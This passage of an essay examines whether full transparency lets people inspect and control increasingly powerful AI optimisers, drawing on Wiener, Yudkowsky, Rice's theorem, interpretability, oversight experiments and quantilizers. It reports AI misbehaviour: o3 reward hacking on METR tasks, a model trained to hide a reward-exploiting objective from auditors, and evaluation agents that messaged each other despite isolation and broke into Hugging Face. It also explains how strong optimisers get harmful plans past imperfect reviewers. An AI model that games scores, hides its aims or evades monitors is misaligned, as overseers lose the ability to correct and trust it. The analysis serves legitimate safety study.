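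Both assumptions are open to doubt for real neural networks, but they more or less hold under full transparency, so we can judge the idea on its merits here. It works perfectly in the two-attribute case. If someone replaces $\sqrt{a}$ with $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$, the robot sets both attributes to 5 and keeps them there. Greater power then helps, because a stronger optimiser gets there faster.

The reply is that someone still has to know that $b$ belongs in the formula. The Outcome Pump is already perfectly retargetable, since its user can enter any wish the device can represent, yet the wish they enter kills their mother. Being able to install an objective is different from having a correct one to install, and the arguments of Yudkowsky, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and Marklund and colleagues all concern whether the objective is correct.

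Wentworth has a better answer to this than the pump's user, because his proposal doesn't require anyone to write out the objective. The AI has already learned a concept of what the user intends from a great deal of evidence about people, and the researchers only have to point to it. Yudkowsky concedes the premise in his 2024 note, where he expects a superintelligence to understand human wishes very well. The proposal also falls outside the 2026 theorem, which assumes that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what the designer's preferences supply. People are part of the environment, and an AI can learn what they want by studying them, without a designer spelling it out. Marklund and colleagues themselves list learning from the environment among the ways to ease the designer's burden.

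The disagreement is about how accurate the AI's concept of human wishes has to be. A concept that is accurate enough to predict what people will say about ordinary situations may be wrong about situations nobody has seen, and a powerful optimiser will search for whatever scores highest on the concept, even if the score is a mistake. This happened with the reward models in 2022, which were also learned concepts of what a judge prefers. Full transparency would help if it let people find the mistakes by examining the concept. But to find them, people would need to know the right answer in strange cases, where their own judgement is least reliable, and they might also need to foresee the results of a long plan.

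If the new objective turns out to be wrong, people can retarget the optimiser again, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive scheme, and a series of rough objectives may do as well as a perfect one. This is a strong argument for transparency as long as mistakes show up early and are reversible, but the pump's user had no time to press the button meant for correcting them.

A retargetable optimiser will serve whoever chooses its target. If its operators want to harm other people, understanding it completely and specifying their objective correctly will make them more effective.

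## What inspection can and cannot catch as the optimiser gets stronger

People can replace a bad objective only if they notice the problem while they can still act. A reviewer with complete access to an optimiser can read its code, objective, reasoning and every plan before the system carries it out. To stop a harmful plan, the reviewer has to know the code, work out what the system aims at, foresee the plan, and judge its effects on the world.

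Extra power makes almost no difference to how easy the code is to read. A chess program that examines every sequence of moves ten deep may differ by a single number from one that goes twenty deep, so anyone who can read one program can read the other. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so the shallower program considers roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ sequences and the deeper one about 8 × 10³⁰.

A written objective also stays just as readable when the optimiser gets stronger, although a mistake in it does more harm. A learned objective gets harder to judge, because a stronger optimiser reaches more situations that nobody has seen before. The reviewer's ability to assess plans and their consequences declines the most.

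### Criticism that comes too late

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought people inspecting a machine might run out of time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he allowed that people may eventually be able to understand every element of any machine they build. But understanding it may take longer than the machine takes to finish its task, and then even a correct criticism comes too late to be useful. He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees.

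The argument holds even if the machine is no cleverer than people. As an invented example, suppose a machine takes 1,000 steps a second and a reviewer needs ten seconds to understand each one. The reviewer then needs nearly three hours to check one second of operation, even if every step is easy to understand.

Wiener's other examples involve a different delay. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, and a huge stock of unsold bottles bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Information about the market reaches him too late, even though the factory is neither hard to understand nor especially fast. An off switch doesn't help someone who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener compared this lack of timely information to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send no signals about their position, so the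 patient cannot stand.

The remedies for the two delays differ. If the machine acts too fast, its operators can make it wait for approval before each important step, though they lose the speed they wanted. Waiting doesn't help much if the harm shows up months after the step that caused it, because the reviewer would have to foresee the harm. For cases where nobody can intervene in time, Wiener concluded that people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

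He also thought that opacity made things worse. Checkers programs that learned from their own games could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours, and he wrote that such techniques take away the designer's effective understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions. But his argument doesn't depend on this premise, since a reviewer who understands everything an hour too late is no more able to intervene than one who never understands it.

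Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program at IBM, replied in the same journal four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes part of his reply. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from rare malfunctions. He said any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

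This is right about where a machine's behaviour comes from, and it is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to rebel. It doesn't answer Wiener, because the factory in his example also has no will and does exactly what its owner specified. The difficulty is with the subsidiary intentions, which can follow from a person's instructions without that person having thought of them. "Get the mother far from the building" was the user's own intention, and the explosion followed from it by rules that the user knew. Samuel's own program is also a problem for his argument, since he put in its rules and it still played better than he did.

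Two decades later, Samuel (1981) thought events had settled the matter. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commenting on an earlier paper of Wiener's, he called Wiener's later concern with automation an almost paranoid obsession and judged his fears largely unjustified. He also noted that Wiener had been relaxed about computers in 1952, partly because he expected them to remain severely limited. Samuel had a fair point about the record to 1981, but the computers of that period mostly stored and processed information under close human direction, so we can infer little from their record about a fast optimiser with a wide scope of action.

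### Predicting the win but not the moves

If there isn't time to watch a machine at work, the reviewer might try to predict what it will do before switching it on. In 2008 Yudkowsky used chess to explain why this gets harder as the optimiser gets stronger. An ordinary player facing Garry Kasparov cannot reliably predict his moves, because anyone who could would play as well as Kasparov. The ordinary player can still be confident that Kasparov will win. Kasparov's moves are unpredictable in a different way from a random number generator's output, because each surprising move brings the game closer to the result everyone expected.

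The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. His proof, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes, is that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. The result still allows statistical predictions that are better than guessing.

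This is plausible as a proof about unaided human talent, but it doesn't cover a reviewer with complete access, who doesn't need to work out the system's decisions independently. The reviewer can run a copy of a chess program to see its next move without getting any better at chess. This takes about as long as the program itself takes, or longer on a slower computer, so Wiener's problem returns in fast-moving situations. To predict a system that acts in the real world, the reviewer must also simulate that world, and the prediction is only as accurate as the simulation.

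The chess example also supports the case for inspection. Someone who knows that a system has a terrible goal and enough power to achieve it can refuse to turn it on without predicting its moves. Predicting the plan matters when the goal looks acceptable and the harm lies in how the system will pursue it. Anyone could reject a pump set to kill someone's mother without foreseeing a gas explosion, but the user whose pump measured only their mother's distance from the building had to foresee the explosion to know that the pump was dangerous.

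### Reading a plan and judging it

Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by his research institute MIRI, lists reasons to expect disaster. In items 28 to 30, he argues that review would fail even if the machine produced a plan, then stopped and waited as long as the reviewer liked.

In item 28, Yudkowsky argues that when an AI is smarter than its reviewers in some field, it searches possibilities that they do not, so they can neither check everything it considered nor see every consequence of what it chose. In item 29, he claims that people cannot inspect an AI's output to find out whether its effects will be good, because the output passes through a huge world that people only partly understand before those effects occur.

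In item 30, Yudkowsky argues that the reviewer cannot avoid the problem by asking only for plans that are easy to check. He is discussing a "pivotal act", his term for a single action large enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If people can't already perform such an act, an AI that can must know something they don't, if only that a particular sequence of actions gets the result. People are then not competent to work out all the effects of that sequence. He argues that an AI whose plans people could fully understand before it acted would be much weaker than people in that field.

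The problem in items 28 and 29 comes from the optimiser's power, and it would remain if the network's internals were fully visible. A reviewer could have every number in the network and a perfect transcript of its reasoning and still be unable to say what a new molecule will do in the bloodstream. The essay's long criticism of inscrutable networks comes elsewhere.

Item 30 proves less than it seems to, because a reviewer only needs to know that none of a plan's effects is catastrophic, which can be far easier than understanding all of them. A hospital administrator cannot predict everything that a new ventilation system will do, but can confirm that it contains no explosives. Item 30 also assumes that safety depends on one enormous action. If people can instead use a series of modest plans and observe the effects of each before approving the next, the reviewer never has to approve a large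 step with unknown effects. Yudkowsky replies that modest plans wouldn't stop a less careful developer from building something lethal a few months later. That is a claim about competition between developers, and a reader who rejects it has less reason to accept item 30.

A planner that chooses actions for their results must have some expectation about those results, and with full transparency a reviewer should be able to read those expectations as well as the plan. If the system had already worked out what the molecule does, the reviewer would not have to, and a forecast that included a million deaths would be a good reason to refuse the plan.

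How much this helps depends on what the forecast contains. The Outcome Pump forecasts nothing, since it resets time until its condition holds. A system that maximises profits may not predict deaths that don't affect profits. Its forecast may also use concepts that its reviewers lack.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores that last possibility in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, where he imagines people serving ants as a superintelligence might serve us. In one version, the people get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms to supply animals they can release beside the colonies and kill. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm. In another version, people may take only actions that ants can recognise, such as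 leading an infected ant away from the others. This prevents anteater farms but also rules out an antifungal treatment, and many colonies die of a fungus.

A strict approval rule leads to the ants' dilemma when the gap is very wide. If reviewers approve only the plans they understand, they lose most of what the stronger mind could do for them, and if they approve the rest, they do so on trust. But people, unlike ants, can write down new concepts, teach them and build instruments. Conitzer suggests that many people who propose ways to align AI may implicitly have a smaller gap in mind. A patient explanation might be enough for a gap of that size.

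### What the impossibility theorems prove

Henry Rice proved a theorem in 1953 about properties of what a program does, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. "Never gives a harmful output" is one such property. Some writers claim that mathematics has already ruled out reliable inspection, and they usually rely on this theorem.

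The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Given any program $M$ and input $i$, we can write a new program that runs $M$ on $i$ and, if $M$ stops, produces a harmful output. If $M$ never stops, the new program runs forever without producing anything, which counts as harmless. We could therefore use a perfect safety checker to decide whether any $M$ stops on any $i$. Since Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, a perfect safety checker cannot exist.

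The theorem assumes full access to the code, so it shows that transparency about code doesn't guarantee knowledge of behaviour. Even a program of a few lines can be hard to predict. One such program takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Nobody has proved that it stops for every starting number.

But Rice's theorem only rules out a single algorithm that gives the right answer for *every* program. A checker can still return "safe" when it has a proof and "unknown" otherwise. It will reject some harmless programs, but engineers who choose what to build can avoid the programs it cannot handle.

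Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI always satisfies a given judge of its outputs. But they observe that one can construct an infinite family of systems that all have a desired property, by starting with a finite set of components and operations proved to have it and combining them in ways that preserve it.

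An ordinary neural network that does a fixed amount of computation always stops. If its input has $L$ bits, a checker can in principle try all $2^L$ possible inputs and apply the judge to each answer. Whether the network always satisfies the judge is therefore decidable, but the check is infeasible in practice, since by common estimates there are more possible 300-bit inputs than atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues use a method that needs less computation, which is to run the judge on each output as it appears and replace any output it rejects with a harmless one that it is known to accept. The combined system then satisfies the judge by construction, however powerful or opaque the network is.

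Putting the network in a loop breaks the guarantee, because an agent that repeatedly calls the model might never stop, and the judge covers only individual outputs. Limiting the number of steps makes the question decidable again. Melo and colleagues say that being able to decide the question does not make a model aligned, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. Item 29 applies here too, since a program can judge whether an output contains a certain instruction, but the harm often depends on what happens in the world after the output is produced. A proof about the program can't cover that without a correct model of the world.

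Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that this escape fails for systems that modify themselves. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker can verify one fixed finite system at one moment, though perhaps only with an impractical amount of computation. But no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next changes itself. The proof applies Rice's theorem one level up, to the property of *staying* safe. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using a second AI as the checker doesn't help, because any AI able to audit a fully general system is itself fully general and needs its own auditor.

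This is a real limit for anyone who hopes to certify a self-improving system once and then leave it alone. But it rules out only a general method, just as Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. An operator can still require a proof before each change and reject any change that arrives without one. Gumbau Mezquita describes safeguards of this sort as sacrifices, since each gives up some of the system's freedom to change, some speed, or some exactness in the guarantee. That is a fair description, but a system limited to provably safe changes may still be extremely powerful.

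Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out checking facts about a program's structure. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, and adds that safety is about behaviour. But structure can guarantee behaviour. If a program runs on a machine with no network hardware, we don't need to solve the halting problem to know that it won't send an email.

A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find out its later state faster than by letting it run through the steps in between. The Earth's orbit is not irreducible, because astronomers can calculate the Earth's position far in the future without waiting for it to get there. Mathematicians have proved that some computations allow no large shortcut. It is a reasonable conjecture that an advanced AI acting in the world would also allow none, given how badly ecologists predict which introduced species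 will take over.

Even if the conjecture is true, it rules out only detailed forecasts. Nobody can track each molecule in a gas, but its pressure is easy to predict. Similarly, if we know that a system can spend at most £100, we can bound its direct spending without predicting what it will buy. Neither irreducibility nor Rice's theorem is about optimisation power, since a useless program can be irreducible and we can sometimes prove how a very strong one will behave. They explain why complete access to a system doesn't give complete foresight, but the claim that foresight gets worse as power increases has to rest on the arguments about time, options and consequences.

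### When checking is easier than finding

People can often recognise a good answer they could never have produced, and much of the hope for inspection rests on this. No known method lets an ordinary computer feasibly find the two large primes that multiply to a given 600-digit number, but anyone with a computer can check a proposed pair in an instant. Similarly, a simple program can check each line of a formal mathematical proof, whether the prover was a student or a superintelligence with bad intentions.

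Most plans are harder to verify. In chess, a player can verify a forced checkmate in three moves by going through the replies. There is no similar way to verify a quiet move that improves a grandmaster's position 30 moves later, and a weaker player may not be able to tell whether it is good. Judging a plan to reorganise a country's food supply is more like judging the quiet move.

A stronger optimiser is more likely to get a harmful plan past an imperfect check. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million (again an invented figure). A planner that proposes a handful of harmful plans by accident will almost never get one through, but a planner that searches a billion harmful plans for ones the reviewer would approve will find about a thousand on average. One in a million is about 20 bits, so although this reviewer may seem careful by any ordinary standard, an optimiser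 that can apply much more than 20 bits of optimisation to gaining approval will get a harmful plan through.

This applies only if the search selects for approval, either because it was trained to or because approval helps the system reach its goal. An exact check, such as multiplying two primes to confirm a factorisation, lets nothing false through, however strong the search is. The argument that checking is easier than finding is therefore reassuring about strong optimisers when the check is exact, but much less so when it relies on a tired person's judgement. People can improve that judgement by dividing a plan into parts or getting other AI systems to criticise it. This lowers the error rate, so a search needs more bits of optimisation to find a bad plan that passes.

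Interpretability research tries to make inspecting a system's internals more effective, and the researcher Chris Olah has proposed four ways in which it could help. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* lists them in his order of importance. Another researcher wrote it after long exchanges with Olah, who was then leading an interpretability team at OpenAI.

In auditing, developers examine what a system has learned before they release it, and if they find a dangerous proxy, they throw the system away and train another. Olah's team practised with an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly alters a network and another has to find the alteration using only interpretability tools. The alteration might, for example, make the network label pictures with both a dog and a cat as rifles. Auditing is meant to reveal the learned objective, so if it works, the reviewer doesn't have to foresee the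 system's plans. According to the account, this depends on the system not actively trying to deceive the tools.

Developers who understand why their models work could also design them deliberately, instead of trying things until a score goes up. Olah compares the present method to building bridges by piling up wood. Someone who has only seen bridges built that way may not know what to worry about in a bigger one.

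Olah also suggests giving feedback during training on *how* a model reached an answer as well as on the answer, much as teachers ask pupils to show their work. He and his co-authors acknowledged that such training may teach a model to look good through an interpretability tool without being good.

In the last use, developers would train a model to predict some body of data and study its internals to learn what it had discovered, instead of building an agent that acts. People would make the plans themselves. Olah calls this a microscope, and agrees that it would probably not compete with agents. Because no superhuman planner is involved, this approach avoids most of the difficulty of judging a superhuman plan, but it also gives up some of the benefits of having one.

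Olah is more hopeful than many researchers that people can translate a whole network into something like readable code, even if the result is as long as the Linux kernel. He expects very simple models to be easy to read, somewhat larger ones to be confusing because they lack the capacity for clean concepts, and stronger ones to be clearer again. He cites InceptionV1, an image classifier that is more advanced than AlexNet but easier to interpret. He guesses that this improvement continues until about human level, after which the concepts remain crisp but become alien. If so, inspection works well until items 28 to 30 begin to apply, then gets worse as people need it more. The account of his views suggests that this decline might not happen if the overseer were a person assisted by AI.

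Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, argued in 2025 that nobody should expect interpretability or black-box testing to detect deception in a superintelligence with high reliability, which he tentatively defined as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Current tools explain only part of what a network does, and researchers have no known correct answers to check their explanations against. Finding a mechanism for deception would be good evidence of deception, but researchers could miss one by looking in the wrong place, so a failed search is only weak evidence that none exists. Nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a network would be enough to rule out deception.

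Nanda still wants the research to continue, as one layer among several. If three checks each miss 10% of dangerous behaviour, only 0.1% gets past all of them when their misses are independent, but 10% does when they all miss the same cases. Looking inside a network is valuable partly because it tends to fail in different ways from looking at its outputs. Nanda is also unsure what large numbers of AI researchers might discover, and his pessimism is mainly about superintelligence, not the powerful systems that come before it.

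### What auditors and overseers have managed

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how much access helps auditors. At Anthropic, they trained a language model to exploit known errors in the reward models that score its answers, and not to reveal this objective easily. Four teams that didn't know the objective then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its replies, and didn't find it.

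This result supports giving auditors access, but it is limited evidence. Only one team worked without the weights, and it also lacked the training data, so the comparison cannot separate the value of inspecting the network from the value of inspecting the data. The successful teams relied on both, along with behavioural tests. The model was also no better at reasoning than the auditors, and someone had planted its objective, which could be described in a sentence.

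To see how the result might change with power, one needs a range of gaps between the overseer and the system. Joshua Engels and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), using games in which one language model tries to get away with something and another tries to catch it. They scored both sides with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the system under oversight has rating $E_s$ in a particular game and the overseer has rating $E_o$, then

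$$P(\text{overseer succeeds})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_s-E_o)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%, and a 400-point gap in the system's favour gives about 9%. These ratings measure skill at the game, which may differ from general ability. Engels and colleagues found that skill at each game was roughly flat for weak models, rose in a straight line as general ability increased, and then levelled off. The steeper the line, the more an advantage in general ability helps in that game.

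They then considered chains of oversight, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which goes on to check one stronger still. For a final system 400 points of general ability above the first overseer, they estimated these rates of success:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate before a weaker judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
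| Wargames | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further for larger gaps. Oversight got worse as power increased in every game, but the kind of task made a fivefold difference at the same gap. Debate did best, which fits the idea that people should look for forms of checking that favour the checker. The overseers worked from text and did not examine the other model's internals, so these figures describe a partly opaque case. Nobody has yet run the same experiment with overseers who can read everything.

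### Reasoning that people could read

Many current systems write out a chain of thought before they act, which gives their developers something like a readable plan. This plan can reveal reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's model o3 did this in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks and in under 1% on another. In some cases the written reasoning discussed the trick openly. When METR described the behaviour to the model and asked ten times whether it matched what the user wanted, the model answered no every time.

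Readable reasoning helped METR find and explain the cheating but didn't prevent it, because the evaluators read the transcripts after the runs had finished. Someone reading the reasoning live, with the authority to stop the run, might have prevented it. That depends on the reasoning staying readable, and training can make it less so.

A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

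METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. From the records, METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Investigators could therefore reconstruct much about the agents' aims six weeks after the event.

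A person who spent one minute on each of 70,000 messages or files would need about 1,170 hours, or some seven months of full-time work, but the attack took three days. This is Wiener's problem at a larger scale than he could have known. Other AI systems can read fast enough to keep up, but then safety depends on how well they can judge the agents they watch.

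## Why opaque but weak or confined systems do limited harm

Opacity alone does not make something dangerous, since doctors have long used drugs they did not understand without disastrous results. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and they have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for about half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

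The philosopher Alex John London used both examples in 2019 to defend opaque AI in medicine. Critics had argued that doctors should not rely on a diagnosis from a system that cannot justify it, even if the system is more accurate than the alternatives. London replied that this standard comes from fields like structural engineering, where people understand the causes well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand. Medical knowledge is much patchier. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there, despite the theories that led researchers to develop them.

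Trusting theory over trials has also hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually showed they were wrong. Researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, then stopped the trial early because those people got more cancer and died more often than the control group. London concluded that careful testing matters more than explanation when little is known about causes, and that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless it brings some other benefit.

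Some philosophers argue that a less accurate model could leave patients healthier if they and their doctors understand it, because an accurate diagnosis helps only if doctors and patients interpret it properly and act on it. This is possible, but it can be tested in trials that measure patients' health, which London recommends.

His case strengthens one objection that Grace and colleagues list against their own black-box argument, which is that people already develop drugs largely by trial and error. But drug trials are informative for reasons that don't apply to every opaque thing.

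One reason is that a pill dissolves in the same way whether or not a researcher is watching. A product can behave differently during a test without being at all intelligent, if people design it to cheat. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars could detect an official emissions test and reduce pollution while the test was running.

The drug must also be used much as it was in the trial. London notes that patients in a clinic often differ from those in trials, so doctors have to guess how well the results apply to them. He therefore wants hospitals to use an AI system only for the specific tasks on which it has been tested, and to keep checking its accuracy as conditions change.

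Finally, the failures that a trial misses must be tolerable. If $n$ patients take a drug and none die from it, the trial rules out only death rates above about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. (At a true rate of $3/n$, the chance of seeing no deaths is about $e^{-3}$, or 5%.) A drug that killed no one in a trial of 3,000 patients could therefore still kill as many as 1 in 1,000. For a serious illness this may be acceptable, because the deaths would come one at a time and doctors could withdraw the drug. If a single failure could kill everyone, 3,000 uses without an accident would be far too little evidence of safety.

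A weak system with a narrow use usually meets these conditions or can be made to meet them. A strong optimiser may not, because it might behave differently when tested.

### Did opacity cause the harm?

Weak algorithms have still hurt people, and critics often blame their opacity. The best-known medical example is a harm that researchers averted. In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, they gave a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted factors.

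Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the researchers refused to try the neural networks on patients, even though the networks were more accurate than a model written as readable rules. The rule-based model had learned that a history of asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says that the team asked the doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld from patients with asthma the treatment that was keeping them alive.

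This error came from a pattern in the data, not from opacity, and logistic regression learned it as well. But in the logistic regression model, anyone could see the mistake and correct it by changing one number. The researchers also knew ways to repair the neural networks, such as retraining them without the asthma patients. They rejected the networks because the networks might have learned similar errors that nobody had noticed, for example that pregnancy lowers the risk.

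They were right to worry. About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to records of 14,199 patients from one of the project's datasets. The model treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective too, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The original project had missed both patterns. The readable model was also slightly more accurate than the opaque methods they compared it with, so on these data the hospital would have lost no accuracy by insisting on a model doctors could read.

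Ordinary testing wouldn't have caught the asthma error. The patients in the test data had received intensive care just like those in the training data, so a model that treated asthma as protective scored well. London argues that the model correctly predicted who is likely to die *given the usual care*, which is a different question from the intended one. Caruana accepts much of this. His slides for *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) describe the model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

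London would test a model on the exact decision it will be used for, while Caruana wants experts to be able to read the model. A trial in which the model decided who went home could reveal the error, but possibly only after some patients with asthma had died. A doctor who reads the rule can reject it before anyone is hurt. In this case, opacity would have delayed the discovery of the harm but not caused it.

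American hospitals did use another flawed algorithm on a large scale. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied commercial software that selects patients for extra care programmes. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

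The software did not use race as an input. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient would cost the following year. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they faced more obstacles to getting care. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so more accurate predictions would have left the bias in place. The fault was using cost as a proxy objective for health needs, which can do harm even in a fully transparent system.

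Obermeyer and colleagues knew what the software had been trained to predict, and they found the fault by comparing its inputs and scores with what later happened to the patients. They didn't have to interpret its internal calculations. To check their explanation, they trained new models in the same way to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

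The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. Changing the target to a mixture of health and cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process, reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Secrecy probably delayed the discovery. Companies usually keep such algorithms secret, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that outsiders can then document a disparity but only guess at its cause.

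Human review of the scores made little difference. Doctors saw information about every patient above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

Australia's Robodebt scheme did great damage with a rule that can be stated in one sentence. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used the scheme to raise $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business's *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The scheme relied on *income averaging*, which spreads a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported while receiving benefits, the government could conclude that it had overpaid them.

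Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work to study and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging their income over the year gives $1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $400 (an invented rule), the calculation shows an overpayment of $300 a fortnight, or $3,900 in total. But the student had no earnings while on benefits, so they owe nothing.

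An expert who reported to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme explains on Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes steady earnings throughout the year. This is unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic and tax years don't coincide. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in her preface, which Tasmanian Times's *Report* (2023) reprints. The commission found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

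The people who ran the scheme could understand this rule completely, and nobody needed interpretability research to find its fault. The rule still stayed in place for years after others had objected. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions against averaging during that time. The rule was less clear to many of the people who received the debts, which probably made individual debts harder to challenge.

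Robodebt also did no searching, so its optimisation power was close to zero. It did so much harm because the government applied a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people and had the authority to demand money from them. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The harm was limited only in that it grew with the number of people the government pursued, and that officials could end it by dropping the rule, which the software did nothing to prevent.

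These cases are a biased sample, because nobody can study mistakes that opacity has hidden completely. The asthma rule nearly went unnoticed, and researchers found it only because somebody had trained a readable model on the same data. The cases therefore cannot show that opacity rarely matters in weak systems. They do show that the cause of harm may lie in the data, the target or how people use the output, and that understanding the system's internals may not be necessary or sufficient to fix the problem.

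### A limit on search that requires no understanding

If weak optimisation limits harm, designers could deliberately restrict how strongly a system optimises. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to do this in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announces it with the example of an agent that has the task of winning money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash. One could try to list everything that such an agent should avoid, but Taylor's *quantilizer* restricts how selectively the agent chooses. It works as follows:

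1. Start with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the trades that a careful person might make, each with its usual probability.
2. Rank the actions by the objective, for example by expected profit.
3. Keep only the top fraction $q$ of the distribution.
4. Choose at random from what is left, in proportion to the original probabilities.

Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the trusted distribution, $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer, and $c(a)$ its cost, meaning any harm that the objective leaves out. Costs cannot be negative. Keeping only a fraction $q$ of the distribution and rescaling it makes each remaining action $1/q$ times as likely as before, and the discarded actions get probability zero. So $Q(a)$ is never more than $\gamma(a)/q$, and

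$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution. People only need evidence that the trusted distribution seldom leads to harm, and they don't have to know which actions are harmful or why.

For example, suppose there are 100,000 equally likely actions, and 100 of them would cause a disaster. An action drawn from the trusted distribution then has a 0.001 chance of causing one. With $q=0.01$, the quantilizer picks at random from the 1,000 actions that score best on the objective. At worst, these include all 100 disastrous actions, and the chance of disaster is 0.1, which equals the bound, $0.001/0.01$. If the disastrous actions score no better than the others, only about one of them will be in the top 1,000, and the chance of disaster stays near 0.001. An agent that always takes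 the best-scoring action has no such protection, since that action may be one of the 100.

With $q=0.001$ the quantilizer chooses among the top 100 actions, which could all be disastrous. The bound is then 1, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. In general, the bound gives no protection once $q$ is as small as the expected cost of the trusted distribution.

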